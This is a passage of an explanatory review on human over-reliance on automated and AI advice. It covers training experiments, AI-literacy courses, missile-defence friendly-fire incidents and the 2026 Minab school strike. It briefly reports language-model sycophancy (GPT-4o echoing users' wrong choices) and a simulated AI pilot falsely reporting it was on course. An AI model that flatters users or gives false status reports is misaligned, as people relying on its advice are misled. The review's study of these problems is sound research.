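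In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), each person answers before seeing the AI's answer. Where the two answers differ, the analysis counts how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Using this method before and after trainees experience automation failures could show whether they become better at judging when to rely on the aid or just less willing to accept its advice.

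### A drone team with a pretend AI pilot

The Berlin aid gave diagnoses to one person at a time. A robotic teammate has its own job, and other people have to keep it informed. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied 30 teams that flew a simulated drone to photograph ground targets. In each team, one participant planned the route and another took the photographs. The pilot was a researcher in another room following a script, but the participants believed it was a computer program.

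Each team went through a slide presentation and a 40-minute practice mission. Ten teams received ordinary training. Ten received calibration training, which aimed to give people realistic expectations of the pilot. The other ten received coordination training, which aimed to make them share information sooner.

| | Ordinary training | Calibration training | Coordination training |
|---|---|---|---|
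| What the slides added | Filler material | The pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, so people should be persistent with it | What information each teammate had, with encouragement to share it |
| The pilot in practice | Sent or requested key information after 60 seconds | The same, but was late to reply, and a researcher suggested a malfunction | Sent or requested key information after 20 seconds |
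| Overcoming the pilot's later failures | Comparison group | No better | Better |
| Efficiency at targets | Comparison group | No significant difference | Better |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" at the end | Comparison group | Higher | No significant difference |

The teams then flew five missions, the last four with two failures each. The analysis left out one mixed failure and divided the other seven into two types. Four were equipment failures, such as the photographer's flight data disappearing or all the screens going dark. In the other three, the pilot was at fault. It misunderstood messages in two of these, and in the third, a simulated cyberattack, it flew towards an enemy position while telling the team that it was on course.

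Johnson and colleagues found that coordination training helped when the pilot failed, but neither coordination training nor calibration training helped when the equipment failed. They had expected calibration training to help with the pilot's failures and coordination training to help with the equipment failures.

They suggest that the coordination teams had learned to send information early, which helped when the pilot had misunderstood something. The teams had not practised what equipment failures required, which was sending information through a different teammate or finding it on another person's screen. If this is right, teams improved at what they had rehearsed, and the training was as specific as failure exposure was in Berlin.

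The advantage of coordination over calibration training is less certain than it may appear from the table. Coordination teams were significantly more efficient than teams with ordinary training, but not significantly more so than calibration teams, whose results fell in between. The efficiency analysis also used more than 900 observations of individual targets from only 30 teams. Targets photographed by the same team are not independent evidence about its training, so the result may be less certain than it looks.

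### Why steadier trust did not help

Teams with calibration training trusted the pilot about as much after the fifth mission as after the first, despite its failures in between. By the end, they agreed more strongly than either of the other groups that they had trusted it. Scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill did not differ significantly, so the evidence for an effect on trust comes from one question.

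Johnson and colleagues interpret the steadier answers as better calibration, because people who expect mistakes should be less shaken by them. That is plausible, but steady trust is calibrated only if it started at the right level. If the pilot misunderstood a team's messages and then reported a false position, the team may have been right to trust it less. To check calibration, the researchers would have needed to compare each team's trust with what the pilot could actually do.

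The task also gave trust little chance to affect decisions. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so when the pilot failed, the others had to keep working with it or give up. Even a team that correctly trusted the pilot less still had to get a message through to it. Accurate trust might lead to better choices in a job where a commander could send a person instead of the robot.

Raees and Papangelis discuss a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Calibration training may have helped teams with the first part, but it did little to prepare them for the second. The coordination teams showed no special sign of trusting the pilot, but they handled its failures better because they had practised useful responses.

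The calibration training also exposed participants to failure, but only mildly. The pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher immediately told them what might be wrong and what to do. In the missions, they had to notice for themselves that the pilot had misunderstood them or was sending false reports. The Berlin results give little reason to expect practice with one slow reply to prepare people for such different failures. A stronger version would have trainees discover and correct a false report on their own.

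The experiment was also not mainly a test of over-reliance. When the pilot kept asking for information it had already received, the team did not need to doubt its advice. The cyberattack was much closer to a commission error, because the team had to disbelieve what the pilot told them. But the published comparison combines all three pilot failures, so it does not show whether either kind of training made people better at catching a false report.

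### Students, short delays and faults with clear answers

Most of this evidence comes from small groups of students. The Berlin participants were engineering students in their twenties, whom Manzey and colleagues consider broadly similar to real operators. Johnson's participants were 18 to 33 and came from Arizona State University and the surrounding area. None of these studies compared novices with experienced professionals. A professional might gain less from one staged failure because they have already experienced many real ones. They might also gain more, if years of working with reliable automation have led them to stop checking it.

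The delays between the early failure and the final test were also short. In the 88-student experiment, both were in the same session, with at most two hours of work between them. The experiment with a week's delay is more realistic, but soldiers may train months before a deployment. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that habits that form over months or years at work had only a few hours to form in the laboratory.

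Van Paassen (2024) extends the case for simulator training with automation and equipment failures to workplaces that introduce AI. Much of the recent research on AI advice has focused on other remedies. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the main remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, for instance by making them think before they see the AI's answer. Others try to improve people's understanding of the system by displaying explanations or the system's level of certainty. Exposing people to failures has the same aims, but it changes their experience rather than the display, so a team could use it with a system it cannot redesign.

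The method may be harder to use with current AI systems than with the Berlin aid. Each of the aid's wrong diagnoses contradicted readings that the students could open with a few clicks and had spent hours learning to interpret. An AI that identifies a vehicle in a blurred photograph may offer nothing comparable to check. Seeing it fail would give trainees a reason to doubt its answers but no way to check them, so they might also reject more of the correct ones.

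## Courses that teach the limits of AI

The Berlin researchers told every participant that the aid could fail, but many still accepted its mistakes. Besides warning people, a course can explain why a language model invents references, show which questions it tends to get wrong and teach people how to check its answers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest that skilled professionals are more likely to accept plausible errors when they have been taught little about where AI systems fail. If so, teaching should help, and it would be much cheaper than putting everyone through a simulator.

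### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in the journal NEJM AI, reports the results.

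Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. The doctors could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could see the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

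| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The reasoning score planned in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) covered more than the final diagnosis. Doctors would earn points for naming plausible diagnoses, citing evidence for and against each one, and proposing sensible next steps. A doctor who adopted a flawed recommendation could therefore lose points on several parts of the score.

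These averages also understate the gap on the cases with flawed advice, because only three of the six recommendations contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the doctors who received flawed advice were right in roughly 62% of the cases it concerned, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Twenty hours of teaching did not fully protect doctors against wrong advice.

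The trial can't show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it and the researchers varied only the advice. Untrained doctors might have done much worse with the same errors, or just as well. So the result doesn't show that AI-literacy teaching is useless, just as the low error rate of West Point's cadets doesn't show that their teaching worked.

The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the harm from the bad advice is hard to measure. One group had good advice available for all six patients, while the other had good advice for three and flawed advice for three. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from missing good advice. If the doctors would have diagnosed 62% of the flawed-advice cases correctly by themselves, the flawed advice did no harm on average. The eardrum study avoided this problem by asking doctors for a diagnosis before showing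 them the advice.

### Teaching compared with no teaching

To measure a course's effect, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an early experiment of this kind with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and the result was discouraging. Some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short overview of how to prompt it.

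One task was a business problem the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. In the working paper, about 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. Learning to get polished answers from the tool may have made consultants more willing to believe them. But the ten-point gap between the two GPT-4 groups is less certain than the gap between either group and the consultants without AI.

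The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard D3's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), but it used a model from 2023, and current models may solve the same problem easily. It also tested teaching people how to use AI rather than how AI fails. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of courses that cover only prompting, but it is limited evidence about courses on AI's limits.

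Puppart and Aru (2025) ran a small, direct test of teaching about limits in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. Both introduced ChatGPT, but only one explained how it works, described its risks with screenshots of its mistakes, and gave advice on using it well. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on this longer text. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

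The 19 students who had read about ChatGPT's limits followed 48.7% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% for the 17 who had not, but this difference was not significant. They also rejected significantly more of its correct recommendations (36.8%, compared with 19.1% in the other group). The lesson seems to have made students more doubtful in general without helping them recognize wrong recommendations.

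That would lead to worse decisions with a more accurate system. At these rates, if ChatGPT had been right 90% of the time, the students who read the longer text would have correctly decided whether to follow its advice 62% of the time, compared with 77% for the others.

The students' answers suggest why doubting ChatGPT helped so little. They rejected its wrong recommendations 69 times, which left them four other answers to choose from each time. They picked the right one only 22 times (32%), when guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Most of them could not solve the puzzles, so rejecting ChatGPT's mistake usually led to a mistake of their own. A course on AI can teach people that an answer may be wrong, but they need domain expertise to find a better one.

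Taking more time didn't solve the problem either. Students who spent longer on their decisions followed fewer wrong recommendations, but they also tended to reject more correct ones.

The experiment had only 36 students, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The published figures are compatible with anything from a fall in over-reliance of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students for skimming the longer text, which removed some of the least attentive people from one group but not the other.

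Other experiments have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In another, by Chiang and Yin, people who read a short warning that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data relied on it less when it was wrong. Skitka's briefing on commission errors had a similar effect.

Differences in what the lessons cover may explain some of this disagreement. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI advisers and finds weak and mixed evidence that general warnings about AI mistakes help. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising. In one experiment covered by the review, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three kinds of task. This makes sense, because they give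 people a reason to check some answers more carefully than others, which a general warning does not.

### Longer courses and practice

A few minutes of reading may also be too little. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop explained how language models fail and had pupils practise judging prompts, evaluating answers and trying again. Two days later, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot and a suggested prompt for each. They didn't know that half of the prompts left out important information.

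| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 40 | 76 |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The pupils who took the workshop were more careful with poor prompts and about as willing as the others to accept good ones. But the workshop's effect on how pupils handled poor prompts was not significantly larger than its effect on how they handled good ones. Pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own got worse results only if they had not taken the workshop. Some instruction may therefore reduce the harm done when people reject something good, because they know better what to replace it with.

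This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the school's timetable determined which classes took the workshop, so the pupils may have differed in science ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues measured how pupils managed their questions to a chatbot, which is quite different from over-reliance on wrong advice. The workshop also combined teaching with practice, so the explanations alone may not account for the result.

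In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. A course might be expected to correct this problem. Sixty adults ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final one. Midway through the experiment, everyone watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. About half, chosen at random, then watched a second video that taught them to leave their own assumptions out of prompts and ask for criticism, while the rest learned general prompting skills.

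After the sycophancy training, GPT-4o was much less likely to rank people's wrong choices in the same positions as they had. But it repeated just as many of those wrong choices overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

In the experiment, people whose first rankings were better also received better advice from GPT-4o, and those who started with more wrong items tended to get more wrong items back. An expert who discusses a problem with a chatbot may therefore have fewer errors to catch than a novice would. This advantage would not apply with a system that doesn't hear the person's opinion first, such as a robot that reports whether a building is clear.

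### Higher test scores and confidence

Most courses end with a test or questionnaire, and scores on these can improve without any change in behaviour. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did an exercise on how language models are trained scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. They scored higher on understanding AI concepts and data, but not significantly higher on recognising persuasion by AI.

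Clerc and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI and their scores on the science problems. After reading the longer text, Puppart and Aru's students felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, even though the text described them.

Teaching about AI could also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people with higher AI literacy were more confident about their performance with AI but judged that performance less accurately. This correlation doesn't show that a course would have the same effect. In the Estonian experiment, the longer text did not significantly affect students' confidence in their answers (an average of 3.58 out of 5, compared with 3.67).

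### Help at the moment of decision

A course relies on people remembering what it taught when they use the AI. A doctor who learned in March that ChatGPT can be wrong has to remember this in July, with a convincing answer on the screen and other patients waiting. The alternative is to display a reminder that the AI can be wrong next to its answer.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial that tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI. According to the trial's listing on DecenTrialz, participants needed at least ten hours of structured training on language models, including practice in evaluating their output. The doctors again diagnosed six patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, this time version 5.1. For every doctor, three of the six recommendations contained planted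 errors.

Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues. The first was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which gave them an idea of how often to expect mistakes. The second was a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

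Both groups had received training and faced the same errors, so the cues probably caused the difference. The trial therefore shows that cues can add something to training. Because no untrained doctors took part, we can't tell whether the cues would work without it.

The study also does not show which cue helped, because the doctors saw both together. The benchmark reminder was the same for every patient, so it could not help a doctor tell a good recommendation from a bad one. In that respect it resembled the general warnings that Blanchard and colleagues found to have weak effects. The traffic light could distinguish between cases, so it is more likely to explain the improvement.

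The light may also have raised doctors' scores without making them more careful. It gave them a second opinion on each recommendation, which they could have followed instead of ChatGPT's. Patients would still benefit as long as the light was accurate, but doctors would be relying too much on the light instead of on ChatGPT.

The light may also be less accurate in practice than in the trial, because the researchers planted the errors. The other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes, so they were well placed to detect them. When ChatGPT makes an error of its own, it may be because the case is difficult or unusual, and the other models may get it wrong too. The light would then indicate that a bad recommendation was sound, making it more convincing. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would be a harder and more realistic test.

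This trial and the earlier one used different versions of ChatGPT, and this one had no group with error-free advice, so comparing the 7.6 points gained here with the 14.0 points lost there doesn't show that the cues undid about half of the damage. This trial's main result also combines the three good recommendations with the three bad ones, so the doctors may have rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice or done both.

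Asking people to make their own judgement before they see an AI's suggestion may help at the moment of decision, and it needs no second system. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, particularly when they saw its explanation first. However, the doctors in the eardrum study made their own judgement first, and wrong advice still misled many of them.

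Another approach is to make people stop and question the AI's work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on people using AI to help them write. The results give no sign that the prompts increased under-reliance, which means doubting the AI when it is right. People without a prompt did this most often, and those who received a prompt about assumptions did it least, but these differences were not significant.

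### What each method has changed

| | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | Fell in some experiments, with no clear change in others | Rose among Puppart and Aru's students, fell in an earlier experiment | Higher scores on questionnaires about AI |
| Experience of failures | Fell in Berlin | Not compared | More checking, even after trust had recovered |
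| Cues at the moment of decision | Not reported separately in the doctors' trial | Not reported separately in the doctors' trial | Better diagnostic scores |

The clearest evidence is that experiencing failures reduces commission errors, but it comes only from students working on a simulated plant. The evidence for cues comes from practising doctors, and the evidence for instruction is the most mixed.

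The comparison is a little unfair to instruction, because most of the experiments tested short texts and videos. None of them compared a 20-hour course with no course. *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, gives some students AI and others AI with training, and is due to finish in December 2026. But it mainly measures how much economics students learn rather than whether they follow wrong advice.

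The three methods also differ in whether they can still help once the support is removed. People can use what they learned from a course or a staged failure for as long as they remember it, but the traffic light helps only while it is on the screen. The doctors' trial did not retest them without it. A completed trial of 480 vocational students in China, described in the AEA RCT Registry, was designed to test whether students keep using a procedure for evaluating AI advice after teachers withdraw the prompts that support it.

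The main difficulty with cues for a robotic teammate is finding a source for the second opinion. Three other language models can read the same patient description in seconds, but a squad with one robot may have no other sensor inside the building. A warning light based only on the robot's confidence would probably stay green when the robot was confident but wrong.

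## Accidents and long-term use of deployed systems

The experiments so far lasted between a few minutes and a few months, and researchers usually chose which errors the machine would make. Armed forces, by contrast, have run highly automated missile defences since the 1980s. In that time, organisations have decided who operates these systems, how long operators train and what they learn about the systems' faults.

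*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two of these defences, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help operators tell friend from enemy, and guide interceptors to a target. Both also have a mode that fires automatically unless a person stops it. Because the systems are so alike, comparing them shows how much an organisation can influence the way people use them.

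### How the Army came to trust Patriot

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an operator must authorise every shot in the system's semi-automatic mode but can only intervene to prevent one in automatic mode. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where the radar picture was more cluttered and mistakes were more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

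The Army changed its view of automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley mentions anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. The Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, and by 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Critics such as the physicist Theodore Postol disputed Patriot's success, arguing that it had missed many of the Scuds.

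After the war, the Army also reduced its crews' experience and training. Something like Lee and See's loop of growing trust and fewer checks seems to have happened in the Army as an institution. The people who set staffing and training had already decided that supervising Patriot took less skill, so this could happen without any operator's attention drifting.

By 2003, the Army had 19 years of experience with Patriot, but its crews had much less. Under its usual personnel practices, the Army moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient, a problem that Hawley says continued long afterwards. Training focused on certifying people quickly, and the Army's board of inquiry later criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. According to Kahn and colleagues, crews became inclined to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question.

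### Three friendly-fire incidents

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to defend itself. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, cites a British inquiry's finding that the operators had about one minute to decide. Testers had already discovered that Patriot could mistake aircraft for these missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operator training.

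Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

Commanders wanted a second look before any further shot, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

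The Tornado shootdown resembles the commission errors in the experiments. In the F/A-18 case, people also misunderstood the machine. Commanders had added a safeguard to put people back in control, but it worked only if everyone remembered what would happen when a launcher left standby.

Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, and Hawley, who leaves out the F-16 incident, counts two in 11. Both counts exclude all the friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries tracked without firing, so neither gives an error rate for the system or its crews.

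### Would a more experienced crew have held fire?

Ding argues that more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk by much, because Patriot's identification problems left them too little time and information to overrule the system. This argument is persuasive for the Tornado shootdown, since the battery's crew had little information besides the display. But knowing about the specific fault might have made them hesitate.

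The argument fits the F/A-18 case less well. The tactical director either did not know or had forgotten that readying the launchers would make one fire, and more practice in that mode might have prevented the mistake. The board of inquiry thought there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

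Requiring a person's approval would not have prevented all of the incidents. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of them Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. As Hawley puts it, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 working paper, and one of the Army's investigators told him that it "predicted everything" that happened. He is therefore a well-informed witness, but also one whose advice the Army had ignored. He claims only that researchers can predict the kinds of errors people will make with automation, not how many or when.

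After the shootdowns, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen the training. In later tests of software upgrades, Hawley still saw similar mistakes, especially when unscripted events put operators in situations they had not trained for. Exposure to failures had a similarly narrow benefit in the Berlin experiments.

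After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, overcorrected by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too fast for a crew to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Within about two weeks, the US military had gone from trusting the system too much to barely using it. Iraq fired no more missiles, so we don't know what harm this under-reliance would have done.

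### The Navy's more sceptical approach

| | Army's Patriot, up to 2003 | Navy's AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement by default | Decisions by people |
| Identifying a radar contact | Heavy reliance on the system's classification | Several qualified officers and sailors, who can do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Message of the training | React quickly and trust the system | Equipment may fail, and training never ends |
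| Worst accidents | Two allied aircraft shot down, three dead | One airliner shot down, 290 dead |

Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. They do not claim that either approach is safer, and the record could not show this, because each service had only a few disasters, years apart and in different kinds of fighting.

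The evidence about Navy training comes from a manual from 1991, three years after an AEGIS crew shot down the airliner, so we can't tell from it what that crew had learned. The Navy may have become more sceptical because of the accident.

Doubting the equipment does not necessarily stop people from firing, either. The manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty and tells sailors to send aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a sailor who doubts the equipment could still shoot down a friendly aircraft by following this rule.

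### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft appeared on its radar. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The crew mistook the aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter and decided to fire only four minutes after it appeared. Their two missiles shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

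AEGIS had accurately shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had also identified the aircraft as civilian. They present the case as a bias against automation, the opposite of the Army's error with Patriot. In the terms used earlier, this would be under-reliance.

But the crew may not have knowingly rejected anything. Early investigators blamed "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread information that doesn't fit. This is close to the false coherence that Mosier saw in pilots. If the investigators were right, the crew's expectations were the main problem. Later analysts put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

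AEGIS did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe, who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War and worked as an engineer at RCA, the manufacturer. Jaffe had pushed for an indicator of the rate of change, and recalled "literally screaming" at his boss about it. His experience might have helped prevent the accident, but he could not get the display changed.

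Another possible explanation comes from a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. AEGIS may have automatically given the airliner a new track number, the label operators use to look up an aircraft. Moments later, the old number belonged to a US Navy aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received correct information about the wrong aircraft. If this reconstruction is right, trusting AEGIS more would not have helped.

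The crew also had limited experience using AEGIS under stress. One officer told Newsweek that the tactical officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. This suggests he lacked experience with the system, however skilled he was as a naval officer. But Ding thinks even the best-trained crew could have struggled to process the data in combat.

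The commander of the USS John S. McCain is a clearer example of a user avoiding automation. The destroyer collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. The commander had become used to running the navigation system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions. This workaround came from experience with the system, but it made the ship less safe because it removed built-in safeguards and let several stations take control of the steering, which confused the crew.

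### Accidents that never happened

Case histories can show how over-reliance develops in an organisation over many years, which no laboratory could reproduce. Patriot's apparent success led to a new default setting, shorter training and less experienced crews, and the consequences took 12 years to appear.

Accident reports can't show how often expertise prevented an accident. When an operator recognises a false track and holds fire, there is no accident to investigate and often no record of the decision. Suppose that experts face 900 false tracks and fire at 1% of them, while novices face 100 and fire at 4%. Investigators would find nine shootdowns by experts and four by novices, although experts were a quarter as likely to fire at any given false track. Accident reports can therefore make experience look useless, or even harmful, if experienced people do most of the work.

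The focus of an investigation also matters, because one that looks mainly at the crew will tend to find causes in the crew. In the 153-page official report on the Vincennes, Ding found more than 70 references to the captain and nearly 20 to the operators' experience, but none to RCA. A government audit of AEGIS testing provides better evidence. The auditors completed their interviews before the shootdown, so knowledge of the outcome could not have influenced the answers, and they had already found that the tests were unrealistic. Crews could often guess when a test threat would come and from what direction.

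### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit it with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

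The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help. That averages more than one every 90 seconds, although many teams would have worked at once and could have prepared targets in advance.

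The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and had not published its findings by 26 November. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections, according to EconoTimes. Most of what the public knows about the role of AI therefore comes from anonymous sources.

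Officials have said little publicly about over-reliance. The White House claimed that all the targets in the war were legitimate military targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. By July the administration had not directly accepted blame for the school, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he was right, that does not rule out over-reliance, since a person also confirmed some of the mistaken Patriot engagements.

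Press reports based on unnamed insiders go further. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. They also said that Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) gives a similar account of the unreleased review. Its headline overstates the account, which also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff as causes.

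In March, however, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed the strike on human error. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

The companies have not accepted responsibility. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. Press accounts disagree about what Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets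 on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

These accounts may be more compatible than they seem. People may have failed to update a record, the software may have passed on the old label, and other people may have accepted it. Whether accepting it was over-reliance depends on what those people could have checked. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. That comparison would have revealed changes, since satellite images show that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to a March report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

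The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, almost seven years before the strike. The note did not reach the people choosing targets because the systems were not connected. If this is right, an expert spotted the problem, but the organisation lost the warning. More experienced final reviewers would have helped only if they also had the time and the means to find that warning.

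### Does long use wear expertise away?

Using automation may also reduce the expertise people need to catch its mistakes. Hawley warns that operators can lose basic proficiency when they rarely control a system by hand, and that simulators may not restore it because extreme situations are hard to rehearse.

In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off over the Atlantic. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, despite stall warnings. Kahn and colleagues describe later concerns that Airbus's protective automation had eroded pilots' skills. But the crew also faced a confusing flurry of alerts, and a single crash isn't enough evidence to separate the two causes.

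The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. After the AI was introduced, they used it on some days and not on others.

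The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

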